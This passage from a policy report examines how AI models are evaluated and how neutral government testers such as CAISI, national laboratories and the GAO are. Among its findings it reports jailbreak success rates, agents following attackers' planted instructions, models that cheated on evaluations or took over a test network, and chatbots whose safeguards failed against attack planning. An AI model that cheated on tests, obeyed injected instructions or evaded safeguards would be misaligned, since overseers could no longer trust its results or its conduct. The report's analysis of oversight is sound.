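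Perplexity's grades show that it could find a known solution, but not that it could have invented one. This limit does not matter if the stated use is searching the literature, but it is a serious flaw in the test if the use is solving open problems. The expert noticed the difference by reading the answers, and a single automated score would have hidden it. Such reading is slow, however, and the first three experiments took about 20 hours of conversation with the models to cover only three problems, all in computing.

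Field-style experiments are much broader. In November 2024, Argonne researchers tried their own problems on o1-preview in 180 conversations. Afterwards, 59% of them said such models noticeably or significantly improved productivity, but only 21% thought the solutions were notably new. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, then scored 125 of the conversations on 29 skills. Cappello and colleagues call this scoring a proof of concept that people still need to validate, partly because AI judges tend to give higher scores than human judges.

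In February 2025, volunteers at nine laboratories brought more than 2,800 problems to a larger session and assessed more than 15,000 responses. Madireddy reports that the AI judge's scores for each skill remained consistent when the team replaced GPT-4o with o1. Both are OpenAI models, so a judge from another company would have been a better check. The problems are good test material because they came from people who would use the model, although volunteers may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

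The Argonne team also has an easy way to test reliability. Chemists can write the same molecule as several strings of characters, so the team asked GPT-4 the same question with different strings. Its accuracy usually fell when the notation changed. An evaluator can run this kind of test without knowing the right answer, because if the model gives two conflicting answers about one molecule, at least one is wrong.

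### Livermore's testbeds for energy companies

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has built a more automated service for the narrower purpose of testing AI models that support energy operations, planning or grid management. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced the testbed, Mjölnir, in April. Users upload a model and run attacks on it. The testbed measures how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to reveal private data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. Utilities, grid operators, vendors, laboratories and other qualified organisations can use it to measure how much more robust one model is than another.

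DOE has not listed the types of model that Mjölnir accepts, but it can test only models that are uploaded to it. A utility could presumably test an open-weight model or a demand-forecasting model that it built itself. It could not upload a closed model that it reaches only through a developer's interface, so the developer would have to upload the model or provide a copy.

Mjölnir also covers only part of what makes a model fit for use. A forecasting model could resist every attack and still underestimate demand on every hot afternoon. The utility would need to test accuracy separately, using its own records.

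The July 2026 extension, Stormbreaker, is for language models and AI agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks change the model and keep everything else the same. But performance also depends on the instructions, the tools and the surroundings. Stormbreaker therefore has two kinds of test:

- In configuration transfer, the evaluator changes one or more components, such as the instructions, and measures the effect.
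- In limit discovery, the evaluator makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

Limit discovery is particularly useful for writing conditions of use. If an agent copes with three equipment failures at once but gets confused by four, a utility can tell its staff to take over at the third. The utility could not set that threshold from a pass mark on a fixed test.

A simulated grid can't show how operators will react to the model. EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* says the institute and utilities will next run trials that put AI assistants into daily work and measure accuracy, trust and effects on operations.

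### Testing for federal buyers

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, runs USAi, an AI platform for federal staff. In March 2026 GSA announced an agreement with CAISSI, then called CAISI, to improve how agencies test models before using them. The centre supplies tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and helps GSA test models in real federal workflows. GSA and NIST will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

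The tests in real workflows are the most promising part, because few published benchmarks use complete real tasks. Shared tools should also save agencies from repeating one another's work. For example, ten agencies that want to summarise public comments could share a test method and much of the software, though each would need its own documents and error limit. GSA's announcement sets no minimum scores.

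A compliance specialist writing in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations can get very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. The same writer praises NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework for making an organisation state its objectives before it decides what to measure. A checklist can be useful, but an agency that starts with one could easily decide what to measure before stating its objectives.

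NIST announced a separate testing platform in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, organisations submit a private dataset and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them without releasing the data. This directly addresses the leaks into training data that damaged SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't correct wrong answer keys, and may make them harder to find because outsiders can't inspect the questions.

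AITE has three tasks so far. The first has 641 trials in which models interpret images from quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons. The second has 10,000 trials on images of variations in human DNA, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies in images.

NIST scores the emergency task with a detection cost function, a measure that typically weighs missed events and false alarms by how much each one costs. The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose 1% of images show an emergency, and a missed one costs 100 times as much as a false alarm:

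| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 10% | 2% |
| False alarms on ordinary images | 2% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Cost per 1,000 images, in false alarms | 120 | 99 |

Model A is more accurate, but model B is the better choice under NIST's weights. Model A would be better if a missed emergency were weighted only 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. A fire service that uses AITE's results should therefore check whether NIST's weights match how serious it considers each kind of error.

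In its road map, NIST (2026) says the AITE platform began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST intends to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, with full automation and a public table of scores and their uncertainties. NIST will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so an agency with a purchasing deadline may not get a result in time. The three current tasks cover what NIST calls basic abilities, so a good score on emergency images would be a reason to try a model in a control centre but wouldn't justify relying on it there.

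### The FDA's context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a well-developed way of tying evidence to a particular use. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information for decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It excludes AI used for drug discovery or routine office work.

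The FDA defines a model's context of use as its specific role and scope in answering a question. Credibility is evidence-based trust in the model's performance for that context. A model therefore can't be credible in general, and a company that wants to use it for a second purpose has to show that it is credible for that purpose too.

The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question and the context of use, then assesses the model's risk. It plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, and records the results and any departures from the plan. The last step is to decide whether the model is adequate for that use. The framework resembles the grant office's check, but its risk step adds a rule for how strict the check should be. DiMe, a digital medicine society, explains that model risk combines the model's influence on a decision, relative to other evidence, with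 the consequences of a wrong decision.

Suppose a drug company uses a language model to sort reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. If a nurse reads every report, the model has little influence, and a modest test may be enough. If the nurse reads only the reports the model flags, the model has a great deal of influence, and missing a report of a death could delay a safety warning. The second use requires much stronger evidence, even though the model and its error rate are the same. The company could also lower the risk without changing the model, by having the nurse read a random sample of the unflagged reports.

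FDA's approach is harder to apply when a drug company rents access to another developer's general-purpose model. The plan for establishing credibility includes a description of the model, the data behind it and how its developer trained it, and the company may know little about any of these. It would have to get the information from the developer or rely more heavily on its own tests. FDA also discusses keeping a model credible throughout its life, which is difficult if the developer can change it without notice, though a contract that fixes the version would help.

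The guidance is from January 2025, and FDA still lists it as a draft. Its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. In January 2026 FDA added ten guiding principles for AI in drug development. FDA wrote them with the European Medicines Agency, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that FDA's drug centre also plans guidance on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

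## Whether a government laboratory is neutral

Drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, and the FDA reviews the evidence. Supporters of government laboratories want a neutral body to test AI models itself, but "neutral" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No financial stake | The evaluator gains and loses nothing by the result | A laboratory tests a model from a company that is helping it build another one |
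| No political direction | Politicians do not decide what the evaluator finds or publishes | An official holds back a report that would embarrass an ally |
| Equal treatment | Every developer faces the same tests, conditions and publicity | The evaluator publishes only the faults of foreign models |
| Openness to checking | Outsiders can see how the evaluator got a result, and can try to repeat it | Nobody outside the laboratory may see the questions |

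An evaluator can have one of these without the others. The National Security Agency (NSA) sells no AI models, for example, but it takes orders from the president and keeps its tests secret.

Government laboratories have an advantage over auditors paid by developers, though the national laboratories are closer to AI companies than their supporters usually admit. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has published careful work. But in 2026 it lost much of its independence from the White House, and the assessments it is known to have released after June are all of Chinese models.

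### What auditors report when the factory pays

The best evidence on money comes from factories. In Gujarat, a state in western India, the pollution regulator requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the regulator's help. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the rules:

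- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit;
- they sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then polluted less, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

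Some auditing firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. This finding matters most for AI because it suggests that an auditor's good reputation is no substitute for good incentives. Under the September 2026 pact, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the control plants did.

The experiment is weaker evidence for government laboratories than it may seem. The auditors who told the truth were still private firms. The researchers also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the repeat measurements. A government laboratory has public funding, but usually no one is sent to repeat its tests, so it has only part of the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

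Repeating a test is harder for AI than for factory emissions. An engineer with the right instrument can measure the same chimney again, but two honest teams testing the same model can get different results because one wrote better prompts. A useful repeat test would need the same version of the model and an agreed procedure. Randomly assigning auditors to developers would also do less to keep auditors independent in a market with six large developers and a handful of qualified auditors, because each auditor would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon.

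### The national laboratories' partners

DOE's national laboratories increasingly work with companies that sell AI models, though they sell none themselves. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs DOE to use the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to build AI for research. The following month DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations to join the mission, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The 24 include every company in the September 2026 pact except Meta, if xAI counts for its owner, SpaceX.

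The Department of Energy (DOE) was looking for closer partnerships at the same time. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) asked industry, investors and others how to set up a public-private consortium, which Congress had called for that summer. The consortium would prepare data from across the laboratories for use in AI models, then use it to develop "self-improving AI models for science and engineering". DOE said this would help the United States "achieve global dominance in AI". The notice only requests ideas, so it is evidence of what DOE wants but doesn't show what any laboratory has promised a company.

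The laboratories are also customers of AI developers. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists who rely on a model for their own research will want the next version, and the developer decides when they get it.

None of this is improper, and a laboratory that has worked closely with a model may test it better. But suppose Oak Ridge is two years into building a materials model with a developer when a regulator asks it to assess that developer's new chatbot. A harsh report could damage the partnership, delay access to the next model and disappoint DOE, which pays for the joint project. Even if nobody asked for a lenient report, staff could give the developer the benefit of the doubt whenever a result was unclear, as often happens in AI tests.

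Federal contracting rules address part of this problem. They require FFRDCs, including nearly all the national laboratories, to be objective and independent and "to be free from organizational conflicts of interest". They also restrict contractors from evaluating their own products without safeguards. DOE's contracts also require laboratories to avoid conflicts when they form partnerships with industry. A laboratory therefore has a clear conflict of interest in evaluating a model it built jointly with a company. Whether it has one in evaluating the company's other models is less clear, because it does not own them and earns nothing from their sales.

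Conflict-of-interest rules for individuals also differ. A criminal statute bars federal employees, including those at CAISI, from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. Most national laboratory staff work for contractors, so their employers' policies cover them instead. A regulator should ask to see those policies and ask whether anyone on the test team uses money or computing from the developer.

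DOE could give each assessment to a laboratory that has no project with the developer, and with 17 laboratories it could often find one. However, DOE itself signed the Genesis agreements, so even that laboratory would have a sponsor that wants the partnership to succeed. A laboratory could still be a good evaluator if it published all its agreements with the developer beside the results and let another body repeat the most important tests.

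### How CAISSI came under the White House

Congress funds the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so its neutrality depends more on who gives it orders than on who funds it. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST still lists the tests of unreleased models that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* interprets the loss of the word "safety" as a sign that the administration preferred light regulation. That is plausible, but the new name alone is weak evidence, because the British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name four months earlier and kept testing models.

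The changes of director in 2026 are stronger evidence. In April the administration picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. The Next Web reports that the administration forced Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

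A recent job at Anthropic would have been a fair reason for concern. Federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of matters involving a company that employed them in the past year, and a director recused from matters involving Anthropic would have missed much of the centre's work. But the administration knew where Burns had worked when it made the appointment. If it was worried about bias, it could have announced which decisions someone else would make. It gave no detailed public explanation, so other candidates had to guess whether the problem was a conflict of interest or simply that Burns had worked at Anthropic.

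The job went to Chris Fall, who had run DOE's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May, soon after Fall took over, the Commerce Department deleted a webpage about a security-testing agreement with Microsoft, Google and xAI without saying why.

In June the White House reportedly ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings. The order is not public, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, cited a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June about it in a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). According to the headline he cited, the White House had reined in the centre as concerns about national security grew. A week before that report, Executive Order 14409 had set up a secret process, led by other agencies, for measuring models' cyberattack skills. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent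 possible", because its results help American companies and researchers.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though an official told reporters the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only weeks before, took over as acting head. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* also notes that the centre was not listed as a participant in Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched that month to coordinate reports of software weaknesses. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

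By mid-October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around when Burns left. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal.

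### The case for being close to power

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. A finding that a new model can break into banks is of little use if it stays in the Commerce Department for a month. The centre had also been left out of at least one important programme.

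ABC News reports that some people also expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including salary, equipment and computing, the centre's $10 million budget, an eighth of the British one, pays for about 33 people. They cannot test every important model, so someone has to choose which ones to examine, which makes it more important who directs the staff. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is helpful but slightly awkward because the centre tests OpenAI's models.

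Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues for leaving evaluations to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. There is no public evidence that anyone at the White House has changed a test result. But the White House has reportedly stopped the centre from publishing, and its science and cyber chiefs now supervise the centre's senior staff. Controlling publication and supervising staff are the main ways a government could influence an evaluator without changing the data.

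Influence and independence need not conflict as much as this arrangement suggests. The centre could brief the White House on the day it finishes a test while its director stays at NIST and decides what to publish. Good coordination requires fast reports and people with clearances on both sides, but the people who use the findings do not need to manage the people who produce them.

### The assessments of Chinese models

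The centre's published assessments of Chinese models are the best public test of whether it treats developers equally.

| Released | Model | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US models on almost every test, easier to misuse and costlier for similar work |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind, but cheaper than a similar US model on five of seven tests |
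| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025; mixed results on safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI (with UK AISI) | Well behind the best US models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | The most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks |

The last three came out after the reported June order. The evidence for the September one is a citation in an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). So the centre did not stop publishing altogether, though some accounts of the order suggest it did.

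The first assessment was presented in strongly political terms. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that "American AI dominates". But the tests did produce some serious findings. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to follow an attacker's planted instructions.

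The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. This is useful to buyers, but NIST lists no matching test for claims favoured by the US government. Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the report was politics disguised as science and showed no backdoors or spyware. The point about spyware is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it does not refute the findings, because a model can be dangerously easy to hijack without containing any.

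In its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) was more restrained and explained more of its method. It used item response theory, a technique from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one-half when ability matches difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

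GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek solves half. To express a model's position in months, the centre then looks for the date when the leading US models reached the same ability.

That single figure depends on which subjects the centre includes and how it weights them. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, by one to five percentage points. It lost by 14 to 17 points on tests of hacking, abstract reasoning and translating software between programming languages. An evaluator who gave mathematics half the total weight would probably have reported a shorter lag. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight. It chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have used the results to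 pick them, but it could still have chosen subjects in which American models were already known to be strong.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model was only about two months behind. Some of the difference may arise because two of the tests on which DeepSeek did badly use unpublished tasks, which a model is less likely to have memorised from its training data. One of these tests belongs to an outside foundation, but the other, PortBench, is the centre's own, and outsiders cannot check whether it happens to suit American models.

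CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has a more specific imbalance in how it tested safeguards. Staff tested American models as the public gets them, including their developers' filters, but downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the bare model on their own servers. If Z.ai adds filters to its online service, the tests would have missed them. This choice makes sense for judging what criminals could do, because anyone can download the weights. The results are a less fair guide for a company that would use Z.ai's service, and CAISI warns that tests of that service could give different results.

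In other respects the centre treated Z.ai generously. Its staff used the company's recommended settings and reproduced some of its published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. For the mathematics tests, they used a special prompt from Z.ai that raised the scores by 5% to 10%. They reported that none of 31 publicly known attacks had hijacked the model, but also that it never refused to help develop working attacks on software. An evaluator who only wanted to discredit Z.ai would have left out much of this.

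Britain's AISI also tested GLM-5.2, as a candidate for the open-weight model best at hacking. AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which fits the centre's finding that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a model released four months earlier. This agreement makes it less likely that American politics distorted the centre's figure, though both governments are wary of China.

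### Which results the public gets to see

Even if every assessment is accurate, publishing only some of them can mislead. Suppose an evaluator tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious fault in three of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, buyers may wrongly conclude that Chinese models are more likely to have serious faults than American ones.

The centre has moved in that direction. In late 2025 it named the OpenAI models that had cheated on its tests, and its GLM-5.2 assessment included scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Two weeks after finishing that assessment, it published the Kimi K3 results with UK AISI. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of building software attacks, against an average of 76.2% for US models that the two institutes did not name.

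Leaving the American models unnamed makes the comparison harder to check. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. An outsider could repeat the test on Kimi K3 but would have to guess which American models to use. UK AISI and CAISI also score GLM-5.2 at 24% on this test, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's earlier assessment. They do not explain the difference, which is small and could come from a change of settings.

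National security is a poor explanation for this pattern. If secrecy were mainly meant to keep criminals from learning which models are good at breaking into computers, the results for open-weight models would be the most important to withhold. Criminals can download GLM-5.2 and strip out its safeguards, while a closed American model stays on its developer's servers behind filters.

White House instructions explain the pattern better. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, so the centre may have had standing permission to publish those after June but no such permission for evaluations of American models. According to NIST, the centre's mission also includes assessing "adversary" systems, opposing foreign regulation that burdens American technology, and ensuring US dominance of international standards. A body with that mission can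 measure a Chinese model accurately, but it cannot claim to be neutral about the result.

American developers also use the results. Fasano and colleagues cite the centre's assessment of GLM-5.3 alongside Anthropic's tests. In those tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude's. The warning may be justified, since a model this capable and this poorly protected is dangerous. But it comes from a competitor of Z.ai, and Z.ai has no comparable government report on Anthropic to cite.

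NDTV's complaint that the centre has revealed little about how it evaluates models applies much more to its pre-release tests of American models than to its GLM-5.2 assessment. The assessment runs to 21 pages and describes its tests, hardware and settings, while the public may not know that a pre-release test took place.

### The export controls on Anthropic

American companies do not always get gentler treatment. In June 2026, Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of concerns about their hacking capabilities. The controls allowed only US citizens to use the models, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes the result as, in effect, a licensing system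 that could later extend to other developers.

Lutnick lifted the controls once he was satisfied that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Mitchell reports that the controls lasted about two weeks, while NDTV reports nearly three.

The centre's role seems to have been technical. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated, and Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Supporters of government laboratories hope for roughly this arrangement, in which independent experts test a repair before a minister lifts a ban.

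The weakness is that Anthropic announced the centre's verdict. The centre does not appear to have published its tests, so nobody else can see which attacks it tried, how long it had or whether its staff added reservations. If the old safeguards were also extraordinarily strong, the public cannot tell why the controls had been necessary.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the government would have treated another company the same way. The centre's July figures allow a rough comparison of two earlier models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on the test of building software attacks, against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on a set of hacking puzzles, by 71% to 66%. The restricted models were newer and may have been far more dangerous than anything OpenAI had on sale. However, the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Axios also reports that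 Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with the Treasury secretary. A published threshold, applied to every developer's scores, would have made the decision much easier to defend.

### Protecting an evaluator from pressure

A fixed term would make it harder for a government to remove a director over an unwelcome finding. A five-year term would outlast a presidential term, and Congress could require written reasons for a dismissal. A fixed term would not have stopped Fall from resigning, and a director with a secure job can still lose staff or money. The protection may also be unconstitutional. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director at will. The head of CAISI has far less power, so courts might accept a fixed term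 for that post.

A duty to publish would address more of what went wrong in 2026. Congress could require the centre to list every model it agrees to test before testing begins, and to release at least a summary within, say, 60 days of finishing. The centre could put dangerous details in a secret annex for cleared officials and congressional committees. The advance list would reveal missing reports. Medical researchers register trials in advance for the same reason, since drug companies used to publish the trials that went well and leave the others unpublished. Developers might be less willing to hand over unreleased models on these terms, so the duty could begin when a model goes on sale.

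Having several evaluators would make it harder for one government or company to control the results. UK AISI is part of a government department and relies on developers for access, so it is also under pressure, but it faces different politicians than the American centre does. In December 2026 it named two OpenAI models that had taken over its practice network, when the American centre had published nothing comparable for months. FAS's plan to put outside assessors between the developers and the deciding agencies would add another check. A second evaluator adds less if it borrows the first one's tests. The Kimi K3 assessment had two governments' names on it, but its broad comparison of hacking ability tested the model on only one set of 41 tasks.

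Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an independent, industry-led body similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. That would make evaluators somewhat more independent of the White House, but it would give the companies more influence over the people who test their models. An arrangement like Gujarat's central pool could limit that influence. Developers would pay a compulsory levy into a fund, and someone else would choose the evaluator.

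The tester could instead answer to the legislature. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes for Congress, and the president cannot simply dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. The GAO has tested safety systems by trying to defeat them. In 2007 its investigators set up a sham company and obtained a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to buy radioactive material.

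In November 2026 the GAO published a test of four chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the safeguards on all four failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. The GAO named these leading American products at a time when CAISSI had stopped speaking publicly about them. It reported failures both by a company in open dispute with the administration and by one whose owner, Elon Musk, had worked for it.

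Like other red teaming, the test proves that the safeguards can fail, but it doesn't measure how often they do or how much the plans would help an attacker. The GAO has no cyber range and much less technical expertise than UK AISI, so it could not replace a specialist laboratory. It might do more good by checking one, since its auditors could examine which tests CAISSI ran, which results it withheld and at whose request, and report their findings to Congress.

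The GAO also answers to politicians. Members of Congress request much of its work and set its budget, which a House committee proposed cutting by about half in 2025. But members of Congress want different things, and some in the president's party, such as Budd, want the test results published. An official who wanted to suppress a finding would have to persuade many people instead of just the commerce secretary.

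## How a regulator could get access and use the results

A neutral laboratory can help a regulator only if it can get access to the model and someone has the power to act on its findings. Developers voluntarily let American evaluators test many models before release, but no federal statute specifies what should happen after a bad result. The European Union has passed laws that grant the powers the United States lacks, though it could not enforce them before August 2026.

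### Four ways to use a laboratory

A laboratory can publish tools for the regulator to run, host a testbed, carry out commissioned assessments or place its staff inside AI companies. Deeper access usually requires more legal power.

| Service | Access needed | Skill the regulator needs | Legal power needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tools | The public interface is often enough | Staff who can run the tests and spot a faulty set-up | None for a model on sale | UK AISI's Inspect |
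| Testbed | Someone has to upload the model | Enough to choose a test and interpret the result | Power over the buyer may be enough | Lawrence Livermore's Mjölnir |
| Commissioned assessment | Weights or a version with reduced safeguards, plus internal documents | Enough to ask a precise question and challenge the answer | A contract with the developer, or a statute | DOE testing under Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill (proposed) |
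| Staff inside companies | Unreleased models, training records and employees | Experienced inspectors | A statute, or unusually generous consent | The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill (proposed) |

Published tools suit a regulator that wants many organisations to run the same test. A grid regulator could release 600 alarm floods with a script for Inspect, and each utility would run them on whichever model it wanted to buy. Developers can download the tools too. Some will use them to find and fix faults early, but others may train their models on the questions.

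A testbed can help a regulator that has no authority over AI companies, as is usually the case for energy regulators. An energy regulator may be able to forbid utilities to use a model in a control room until the model has been tested on the testbed. Utilities would write that condition into their contracts, and a developer that wanted their business would upload the model. One small utility could not insist on this by itself, but a developer would find it hard to ignore a rule that covered all utilities.

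In a commissioned assessment, the regulator sets the question and the laboratory designs the tests, as national laboratories do for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require such assessments for the most heavily trained models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would receive formal risk reports, and DOE would arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. Testers who don't know whose model they are testing can't favour its developer, although a model's style often reveals who made it.

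Inspectors stationed inside a company could examine a model months before an outside evaluator does, as well as models that the company uses only internally. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. American bank regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks. But placing five inspectors at each of the six companies in the September pact, at $300,000 per inspector, would cost $9 million a year, nearly all of CAISSI's present budget. Inspectors may also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside. A regulator can limit this by moving them between companies, but each company would then worry about its secrets reaching a rival.

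### What American evaluators get by agreement

On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISSI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre can test the companies' models before and after release and do related research. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 agreements remain in force on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Meta, which signed the September pact, was not among the five companies with agreements in May.

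By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had not yet released, so developers clearly do cooperate. But the number doesn't show how long the centre had for each test, or whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

Developers often give evaluators versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators learn most when they also test the normal version. Suppose the version without safeguards completes 12 of 20 attack tasks and the normal version completes none. The model is then dangerous without its safeguards, so the regulator should ask how hard they are to bypass and how well the developer protects the weights from theft. Those questions are less urgent if neither version completes any tasks.

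The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members in November 2024:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA;
- DOE and ten of its national laboratories;
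- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members jointly develop tests, assess risks and carry out red teaming in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. The 2024 memorandum between DOE and Commerce sets out which department leads on each subject.

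TRAINS could be a good source of expertise for a regulator, but its founding agencies mostly defend the country, fund research or run laboratories. A bank or grid regulator that wanted an assessment would have to ask CAISI for one, and the developer could decline to take part. NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and keep the government informed. A regulator that wanted to restrict a model would need legal authority from another source.

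### Executive Order 14409

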